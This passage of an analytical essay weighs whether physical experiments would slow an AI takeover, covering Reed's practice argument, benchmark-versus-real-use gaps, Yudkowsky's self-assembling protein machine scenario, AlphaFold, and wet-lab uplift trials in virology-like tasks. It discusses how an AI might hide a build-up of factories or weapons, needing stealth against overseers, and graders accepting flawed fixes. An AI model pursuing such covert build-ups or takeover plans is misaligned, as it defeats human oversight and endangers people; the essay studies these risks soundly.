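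Rentosertib's development involved both fast and slow physical tests. Ren and colleagues at Insilico reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024 that they went from finding a biological target to choosing a molecule for preclinical testing in roughly 18 months. At that stage chemists could make a candidate, test it at the bench and use the result to choose the next one. The later trials in patients have taken much longer. Both stages required laboratories and people, but bench tests produce results far sooner than tests of a drug's effect on human lungs. One drug cannot settle the question, especially since people did the bench work and nobody ran the same search without AI. Trials of whether AI helps people do bench work address it more directly.

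| Work | Needs physical access? | Easy to check? | Time to a verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | No | Yes, by computer | About a day for the Riemann proof | Riemann hypothesis proved |
| Physics calculations | No | Yes, against a known answer | Short | 49 of 50 right |
| Open-ended AI research | No | No | Days of expert review | Both papers rejected |
| Simulated diagnosis | No, the simulation supplies test results | Yes, against a known diagnosis | Short | 83 per cent, against 36 for physicians |
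| Finding a drug candidate | Yes | Yes, by assay | Hours or days per test | Candidate chosen in about 18 months |
| Testing a drug in patients | Yes | Yes, with enough patients | Years | Phase 3 began in September 2026 |

On this evidence, physical access matters largely because it makes feedback slow and expensive. AI's disadvantage shrinks when a physical test is quick, and AI can fail at desk work that has no clear test. But the table has only six rows. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a more systematic attempt to find the cause, tested several explanations of AI's uneven strengths against METR's records of agents at work and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributed most of this to the method and the dataset, but also became more doubtful that simple, measurable properties of tasks would explain the pattern.

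### Does AI have to practise in the real world?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) offers a version of the bottleneck objection in which the bottleneck is practice rather than machinery. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed expects that if an AI company automates its own research and lets each model build a better successor inside its data centres, the models' test scores will climb, but their ability to run a company or design a useful weapon will lag far behind.

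Reed reasons that models get good at what they practise, and that they have nothing to practise on for most tasks. The code that programmers left online is their actual work, whereas negotiators and generals left mostly descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that the missing data will appear only when companies deploy AI throughout the economy and see what works.

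Reed anticipates three replies:

- *Models could learn more from each example.* He answers that this does not help if there are no examples.
- *Models could practise in simulations.* He answers that a simulator has to know what success looks like. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known coding test. What customers or voters will choose is harder still to simulate, because in many cases they have not yet formed the preference.
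- *Models could learn on the job.* He answers that researchers could not tell a good method of learning on the job from a bad one without a varied set of real jobs to try it on.

The Riemann proof shows that Reed's exception for coding has to cover mathematics too, which AI can practise inside a data centre because a computer can mark each attempt. That doesn't help with negotiating, though. A better reply to Reed is that people learn calculus and chipmaking in a few years, even though evolution never gave our ancestors practice at either. Reed fairly cites evolution as a learning process that needed a diverse set of problems, but that set did not have to include the problems people now solve. If training on code, mathematics and other checkable work produced a similarly general ability to learn, an AI could start a new task badly and become good at it after modest practice. In May 2026,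 Reed saw no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning generalises like this, and the failures of open-ended research agents give him some support.

Faster progress inside AI companies does not refute Reed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. But the finding is based on an index of benchmark scores, which Reed predicts will rise. The public cannot examine much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

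Comparisons of benchmark results with everyday use fit Reed's view better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that benchmark trends imply AI can complete 80 per cent of the time with what OpenAI and Google reported from their own work. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Missing training data may not be the cause, since real requests are often vague and depend on things the agent has not been told. Whatever the cause, the gap is a reason not to treat test scores as a measure of what an AI could do after leaving the laboratory.

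If Reed is right, a sudden takeover by an AI that had improved itself in secret is much less likely. He imagines such a system making elaborate plans that fail against real opponents. His argument is less reassuring about a slower takeover, in which AI would gain the missing skills by working in companies, armies and governments. By the time it had them, people might have handed over much of the control that sceptics such as Lee count on them to keep.

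### A growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they doubt forecasts based on verifiable tasks. Their evidence includes the two rejected papers from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped run.

Those papers show a wide gap, but showing that it is growing would take measurements from at least two different times. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. An earlier experiment from the same research programme went better. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which involves many steps besides writing code. According to daily.dev's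 summary of the experiment, the agent did this almost unaided for about $1,000, making two errors. AI can therefore sometimes complete long, messy tasks, though success in this one was unusually easy to judge because the app was either in the store or not.

The best reply to the claimed chasm between checkable and open-ended tasks is METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that the length of largely software tasks that AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have reached up to 27 hours of skilled human work. The update also found models improving on hard-to-score tasks. Both sides could be right, since the gap can widen while performance rises on both kinds of task. For takeover risk, the size of the gap matters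 less than when open-ended ability becomes good enough to be dangerous.

For now, people supply much of the judgement, even at the leading companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

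Some of AI's weak areas matter directly for a takeover. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. An AI would need all three to conceal a build-up of factories or weapons from people who might stop it, and more robots would not provide them. But METR's findings predate the current models, and an AI could practise some of these skills without physical access, in contests against copies of itself.

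## Can calculation replace experiments?

If a lack of physical access would hinder an AI mainly by making feedback slow and expensive, an AI that could calculate the results of experiments would need far less access. In the extreme case, it could design a new technology by calculation alone, and the technology would work the first time people built it.

### Yudkowsky's scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has described such a case for years. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that has learned to predict how proteins fold. Proteins are the chain molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells. Much as in the scenario Kelly mocked, the AI orders proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building better machines. In Yudkowsky's version, it also finds someone to combine the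 ingredients who doesn't know what they are for. He guessed that this might take about a week once the AI could predict folding, and supposed that a real superintelligence would think of a faster method.

If such a plan is possible, it answers most of the sceptics' objections, because the AI would need no factory or workforce of its own and people would have almost no time to notice.

Some machines of this general kind already exist. The *If Anyone Builds It* page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* points to algae, which are microscopic solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day. Every living cell also contains ribosomes, which build proteins according to genetic instructions. The page argues that evolution produces poor designs and that engineers could do much better with stronger materials. It says the remaining work looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge"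 and predicts that testing will not take very long.

According to the same page, though, a first idea for a complex new design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere", and the book's case does not depend on nanotechnology. So both sides expect some testing and again disagree about how much.

### Why sceptics expect trial and error

*Contra EY*, a 2022 essay whose title uses Yudkowsky's initials, splits the plan into steps. The AI has to design proteins that form a tiny factory, adapt them to what commercial laboratories can make, design the machines the factory will build, and then get everything made. According to the essay, the plan assumes without argument that the AI can do all this without the failures that human inventors learn from.

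The essay supports this with history. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both drew on decades of earlier work. Progress was slower when inventors had little to build on. It took 27 years to get from the Wright brothers' first efforts to a mass-produced aeroplane, and 36 years from early laboratory work on mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine. The essay concludes that an AI would need 30 years or more for a radically new technology, because people would still have to do its experiments.

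Thirty years is too long for a minimum, though. The Wrights had a working aircraft after four years, and a machine that copies itself would not have to wait for a manufacturer to mass-produce it. One reader pointed out in a reply under the essay that the historical gaps also include long periods when few people were working on the problem or the necessary materials did not exist.

A better argument is that nobody has measured the parts of new molecular machines. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already tested every chip on it and published how it behaves. A designer of molecular machines has no such catalogue, and must either make each part and measure it or calculate its behaviour from the laws of physics.

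### What an exact calculation costs

Physicists have known the Schrödinger equation for a century. It describes how electrons behave, and electrons determine which atoms stick together and how strongly, but the equation is difficult to solve.

Suppose a programmer divides space into a grid with ten points along each of its three dimensions. Describing one electron takes 10³ numbers, one for each place where it might be. Two electrons repel each other, so the programmer cannot treat them separately and needs a number for every *pair* of places, or 10⁶ in all. With *K* points along each dimension and *N* electrons,

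numbers to store = *K*^(3*N*)

A water molecule has 10 electrons, so even this coarse grid requires 10³⁰ numbers before the computer begins to solve anything. Each further electron multiplies the total by a thousand. The basic unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and requires 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Scientists therefore approximate. In density functional theory, they track only how densely electrons fill each region of space, which takes far fewer numbers, but they have to estimate how the electrons affect one another. The simplest common estimate, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a gas of uniform density. Its computing time grows roughly as *N*³. A more accurate method called GW grows roughly as *N*⁴. The table assumes that LDA takes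 one minute for 100 electrons on a particular supercomputer, and ignores every difference between the methods except how their computing time grows.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A protein of 300 amino acids, which is not a large one, has more than 10,000 electrons.

Even GW, which takes more computation than LDA, is sometimes inaccurate. One standard test is to calculate a material's band gap, the range of energies its electrons cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED, for example. LDA often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. An improved form of GW that van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev tested in 2006 was much more accurate, but it was still off by about 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

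These computing requirements come from particular methods, and an AI might find better ones. Designers can also sometimes avoid the problem. If a part is stiff and moves slowly enough that no chemical bonds break or form, a model that treats atoms as balls on springs may be adequate, and it takes much less computation. But the scenario needs machines that make and break bonds, and the simpler models fail there. Nobody has shown whether a fast and accurate method exists for every such case.

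### How small errors grow

An error of a few per cent would not matter much if it stayed that size. In chemistry it often doesn't, because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross:

rate ∝ e^(−*E*/*kT*)

Here *E* is the barrier and *kT*, a measure of the heat available, is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. If a simulation puts the barrier 0.1 electronvolts too low, it predicts a reaction about fifty times too fast. A step predicted to take a minute would take most of an hour, and an unwanted reaction might finish first.

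Errors also build up across steps. Suppose a plan has five untested steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working at the first attempt. If the chances are independent, the whole plan has only a 33 per cent chance of working the first time. At 50 per cent per step, that chance falls to 3 per cent.

The Nanofactory Collaboration illustrates these problems. Led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle in the early 2000s, it hoped to build objects by placing atoms mechanically. They chose diamond for its stiffness and simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The calculations revealed real problems, such as tools that would fuse if they touched. In one set of simulations, the better version of the tool pulled the carbon off again four times out of five, but in a later, more elaborate set, it left the carbon in place every time.

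No experiment ever settled which was right. In 2008 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began trying such work on real diamond. After ten months his group had only a few poor images of the surface. The microscope's tip kept losing its shape, and to restore it the group had to move the tip to a metal sample and back. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether the atoms were in the right place. The group switched to silicon, which is easier to handle, and had more success.

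A small project on one difficult material is weak evidence about what an AI could do with better choices. It is better evidence that a designer working purely by calculation must first know what to calculate. The theorists simulated the chemical reaction but not the upkeep of the microscope tip, which caused the trouble. Moriarty had spent years preparing tips, and had warned in 2004 that getting a good one took a lot of time and patience.

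### Is the answer already in the data?

Yudkowsky's main reply is that people waste most of the evidence they have. His parable *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a world where Einsteins are common. Its astronomers receive a coded picture of about four million bits, then another every ten years. From a few of these pictures, they work out the physics of the universe that sent them. They later take over that universe by much the same method as in the nanotechnology scenario, in what its slow-witted inhabitants experience as three days. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

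On average, one bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so twenty well-chosen bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million. A single photograph contains millions of bits, so the theoretical limit on learning from evidence is far beyond what human scientists achieve.

That limit applies only if the bits bear on the question. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of someone who has three siblings and mentions that the first is male and the second female. No intelligence could work out the third sibling's sex from that statement. Yudkowsky accepts the principle in his parable, writing that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal applies the principle to the apple, arguing that nobody would have reason to consider general relativity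 when much simpler physics explains the frames equally well.

The apple hardly matters for a takeover, because an AI could read about general relativity in an encyclopedia. But it could not look up how a molecule that nobody has made will behave on a surface that nobody has studied. Thousands of papers about similar molecules may or may not contain enough indirect evidence to settle this. Whether they do has to be determined separately for each property, and can't be settled by general arguments about the power of intelligence.

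Sometimes the evidence needed to test a theory already exists. *If Anyone Builds It* cites general relativity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before. The book argues that careful thinkers could tell the theory was right without waiting for the eclipse observations of 1919. But Einstein was lucky that someone had measured Mercury's orbit so precisely. The example supports Yudkowsky in cases where good measurements exist, but it also shows that this kind of reasoning depends on them.

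### Fewer tests and easier designs

Calculation can save a lot of time without replacing every experiment. Materials scientists with thousands of candidates already use a rough simulation to discard perhaps 90 per cent of them, run a slower one on the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory. The simulations can be fairly inaccurate, since they only have to show roughly which candidates are promising.

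An AI could also learn more from each experiment it still had to run. *If Anyone Builds It* compares software, which engineers write quickly and fix as they go, with space probes, which they plan for years and pack with instruments because a second launch costs so much. An AI that thought much faster than people would have a similar reason to plan each laboratory test carefully, because the wait for results would be long relative to its speed of thought. It could test many guesses at once, or build a device that works whichever guess is right.

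Another reply is that the AI can choose which molecules to work with, so it only needs to find some that are both useful and predictable. A reader of *Contra EY* made this point about proteins, suggesting that an AI would avoid those that were hard to predict and build from many simple pieces instead. Engineers routinely design around things they can't calculate. A tap delivers water reliably even though nobody can calculate how the water swirls inside the pipe, because the pipe confines the swirling. Before anyone could calculate the stresses in a bridge, people built bridges that stood for centuries by making them much stronger than seemed necessary.

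A proof that some molecules are impossible to simulate would not stop a designer who could do without them. This answers much of the argument that simulation takes too much computing power, but less of the argument about unmeasured parts. Chip designers can ignore the physics inside a transistor because other people spent years making transistors, measuring them and throwing away the bad ones. Somebody would have to do the same for molecular parts, at least once. Proteins are the obvious place to start, since nature has already made many of them.

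### What happened with protein folding

A protein begins as a chain of amino acids and folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can easily read the sequence of the chain, but for about fifty years they could not reliably predict the shape from it. Checking every possible shape is hopeless, because a chain of 100 amino acids would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes even if each amino acid could take only three positions.

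Yudkowsky recalls critics telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence might need planet-sized computers to solve protein folding. It is unclear how many experts believed this, because people who later looked for written examples found few. Yudkowsky himself had thought folding might be the hardest step in his scenario, and he argued only that an AI could predict the shapes of proteins chosen for being easy.

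Both underestimated the progress that followed. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, entered a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had recently determined but not yet released. DeepMind reported a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. The contest used natural proteins, not specially easy ones. AlphaFold could only predict structures and was nowhere near a superintelligence.

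AlphaFold succeeded by learning how sequences correspond to shapes from experimentally determined structures, without simulating electrons or following the chain as it folded. Scientists have deposited these structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, since the early 1970s, and it held around 194,000 of them by the early 2020s. AlphaFold also compared each protein with its relatives in other species. If two distant links in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to be matched by a change in the other.

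AlphaFold drew on two enormous sets of earlier experiments: half a century of laboratory work, and billions of years of evolution, in which new proteins arose and the ones that functioned were kept. Lowe (2023) remarks in *Making Up Proteins* that evolution left "no annotations in the code and no documentation", which is why it took so long to learn from the results.

AlphaFold may not have needed all of this data. Ahdritz and colleagues (2022), whose study is listed in the *'AlphaFold' directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, retrained a copy of AlphaFold 2. It still predicted unfamiliar proteins well after they drastically cut the number and variety of structures it learned from. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that people leave a lot of information unused, because it means biologists had enough structures to solve the problem years before anyone did.

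### From predicting proteins to designing them

In 2022, *Contra EY* listed what AlphaFold could not do. AlphaFold gave one shape for each protein, although real proteins move and change shape with their surroundings. It left out the metals and small molecules that many proteins need to work, and the essay added that AlphaFold could not handle groups of several proteins. The essay argued that an AI would need decades of laboratory work to fill such gaps.

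Some of those gaps closed within two years. In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a new version of AlphaFold that predicts the structures of other biological molecules as well as proteins, according to a news article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. That autumn, the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two of AlphaFold's developers and to David Baker, a pioneer of protein design. Design is closer to what Yudkowsky's scenario needs, because it starts from a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence to produce it. In 2024, Bennett and colleagues designed small antibodies by computer and confirmed in the laboratory that some attached to their targets almost exactly as planned.

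However, only some of the designs worked, and the team had to make and test them to find out which. Attaching to a target is also much simpler than building something. A working molecular factory would need many parts that move, react at the right speed and don't interfere with one another, and correctly predicting each part's shape doesn't guarantee any of this.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who founded the field of molecular nanotechnology, has every reason to be optimistic about it, so his caution about timing carries weight. He proposed in 1981 that protein design would open the way to building with atomic precision. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that the main obstacle on that path has now "melted away", but that the chain of developments still ahead "remains long" and runs through several further generations of materials and devices. He disagrees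 with the sceptics in expecting design to be the slow part and AI to set the pace, but the work he describes would still take much longer than a week. Enthusiasts have been too hopeful about the timing before. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

### How many rounds of testing?

AlphaFold refuted one common form of the bottleneck objection, that an AI cannot predict what it cannot simulate exactly. Exact simulation of protein folding was out of reach in 2020, but AlphaFold predicted protein structures without it. Anyone who now argues from the number of electrons alone that an AI cannot solve some other problem has to explain why a similar shortcut won't work there.

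The shortcut depended on a large, consistent, public record of what AlphaFold was predicting. Such records exist for natural proteins and some ordinary materials. There is no such record for machines that nobody has built, so an AI would have to create one by experiment or show that evidence about other things was enough. AlphaFold is weak evidence that an AI could show this, and it is a single success that people remember partly because it was spectacular.

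The delay to a takeover would depend on how many rounds of testing remain. Suppose, for illustration, that ordering, receiving and testing a batch of parts takes two weeks. Five rounds would then take ten weeks, and a hundred would take almost four years. The thirty years in *Contra EY* would correspond to 780 consecutive rounds. An AI could cut the number by testing more designs in each round, but it would have to place larger orders and involve more people, any of whom might ask what the work was for.

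Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the real number, the kind of gap Epoch AI complained about. It thinks such estimates are worthwhile because people have sometimes used calculation to make correct predictions far in advance. In 1903, the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space and that gunpowder could not. He was right, and a rocket first reached space 41 years later.

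## Does AI's laboratory knowledge work at the bench?

Tests that calculation cannot replace have to happen in a wet lab, where people or machines handle real chemicals and living material. AI models are good at answering questions about this work. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialities.

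A sceptic can accept this score but doubt that it matters, because someone following an AI's advice still has to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep cells free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI helps beginners do this work.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

For the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but the organisers blocked their access to AI.

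Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to produce but not how, and the list of supplies included unnecessary items. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

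The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. Forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

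The results for separate tasks, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, look slightly better for AI:

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
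| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |

The strongest sign that AI helped came from the cell-growing task. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, with 80 per cent of the AI group succeeding against 63 per cent of the comparison group. But the researchers compared several tasks without adjusting for the greater risk of a chance result, so this finding needs repeating.

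Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it, but it probably did not triple it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

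They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the other group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps came in sequence. If more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to lead at the later steps too.

### What went wrong

The AI models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but did much worse at helping them join DNA, which required participants to pick the right pieces from a collection and choose a suitable method. Hong and colleagues report that the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

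At first, this did not seem to explain many failures. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded, so most failures appeared to come from a lack of hands-on skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a different conclusion after researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Their account divides the 77 people as follows:

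| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people whose last attempt followed a workable plan, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Novices in general might do worse with a good plan, since the people who found one may have been more capable to begin with. Some of the 31 with a bad plan would probably have failed at the bench anyway. But choosing pieces of DNA from a list of sequences takes no manual skill, so at least some of what had looked like a lack of such skill was bad advice, which better AI could correct without any new access to the physical world.

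Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. However, they compared the quality of advice, and good advice would not have been enough for everyone to succeed, because 17 people failed even with a workable plan.

The cell-growing results also count against the idea that tacit knowledge is an impassable barrier. Biologists usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the novices managed without either a mentor or AI. Many probably learned by watching, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

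### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot gave a more encouraging result, but on much less evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Their task was to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, which took about three days. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

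Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in four. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot did not measure what novices could do alone. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper puts the other group's total at three, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two.

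The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In preparatory work, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the experiment down.

### Why test scores and bench results came apart

An expert writing a test question includes the relevant details, but a novice asking for help may not know which details are relevant and may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants in the Active Site trial sent the models an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, even though photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. Participants who used AI more were not detectably better at growing cells.

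Novices benefit a lot from AI when they work on a computer, so poor questions cannot be the whole explanation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The tasks differed from those in the Active Site trial, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that something about bench work makes good answers less useful.

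Handling skill and time are the obvious candidates. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, estimates that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, and that running a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years, by the same estimates. These figures come from experience rather than measurement, but they fit the trial fairly well. Its 156 hours of laboratory time, about four working weeks, were enough for most people to learn to measure liquids but not for most to finish the longer tasks.

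Jia and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not rely on inexperience to keep people from misusing biology, because the skills needed for the simplest kinds of misuse are quick to learn. For an AI trying to develop a new technology, the skills that take longer to learn matter more, because new experiments will fail in ways that nobody has written down.

The trial might also have missed a real benefit. Its organisers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. At such a low completion rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36 per cent of the time, and a tripling 73 per cent of the time.

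Finally, the models are old. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, and four new leading models came out during the trial. Tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that newer models still lack some of the judgement that laboratory work needs. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found models fairly good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse where an expert would rely on tacit knowledge or a feel for which approach is most likely to work.

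*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. A one-sentence hint showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. However, the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for proposing a different experiment that would have worked just as well.

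Even a good score on such tests would not show whether AI now helps people at the bench. No trial like Active Site's appears to have been published for the 2026 models. In an essay on METR's website, one of the trial's organisers explains why such trials lag behind the models. Active Site's cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. The organiser proposes running such trials every six months.

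### Nobody has tested experts

Both trials tested whether AI could make a beginner competent. The most important missing evidence is about people who already have laboratory skills, because an AI that needed experiments done would have little reason to choose beginners if it could hire or persuade professionals.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. Experts can ask precise questions and discard bad answers, which many of the novices could not do. But experts have less to learn from a model that mostly repeats the literature. It is hard to say which effect is larger without a trial. METR notes that trials with experts would be harder to run, because expert teams are hard to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and research with dangerous uses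 needs closer oversight.

The Active Site trial also left out obtaining supplies, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. The novices decided when to consult the AI, what to tell it and whether to follow its advice. A person who carried out an AI's instructions and reported every result might do better, or might follow more of its bad advice.

### When AI chooses and people carry out

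In *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 try to improve a common procedure for joining DNA and getting it into bacteria. GPT-5 proposed changes, skilled scientists tested them at the bench and uploaded the results, and GPT-5 used those results to propose more changes. The scientists gave it no scientific guidance.

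The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the starting procedure from the same amount of DNA. The scientists confirmed this in three independent experiments. When they retested the eight most promising changes to the joining step, many had smaller effects than at first.

OpenAI's figures show that most of GPT-5's improvement came from a single round of testing, with no chance to learn from earlier failures. GPT-5 improved the DNA-joining step 2.6-fold over five rounds and 44 trial reactions. For getting the DNA into bacteria, it proposed 13 changes in one batch, and the best of them produced a 36-fold improvement. That change was unexpectedly simple, and some procedures can evidently be improved a great deal by trying a dozen sensible ideas.

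This was an easy case in other respects. Each test took only a day or two and gave a number that GPT-5 could try to increase, and AI does well with such quick, clear feedback. OpenAI says the gains are specific to its experimental set-up, and does not expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most uses. The study had no comparison group of scientists working without AI, so it cannot show how much faster GPT-5 was.

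### Laboratories where machines do the handling

In the same project, Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails built a robot that turns written instructions into laboratory work. They had it run the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The improvement raised the robot's results by a factor of 2.13 and people's by 2.39, so the robot was nearly as good as a person for comparing the two procedures. But with either procedure, it obtained only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

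In a larger experiment, described in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an already automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Robotic arms and tracks there carry plates of samples between instruments. The researchers wanted to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, software checked each design for mistakes, and the machines prepared and measured the mixtures. In six months they tested 29,527 mixtures, about 160 a day. The cost fell to $422 per gram, 40 per cent below the best published result.

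People did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. They prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 noted that supposedly identical samples gave very different results, staff changed the stock solutions and tested by hand whether ingredients were settling out. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had requested. Midway through, they improved the DNA and the cell extract used in every mixture, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the best previous result. Performance then jumped, and it is impossible to tell how much of the jump was due to GPT-5. The $422 figure comes from final tests that people carried out by hand in small tubes.

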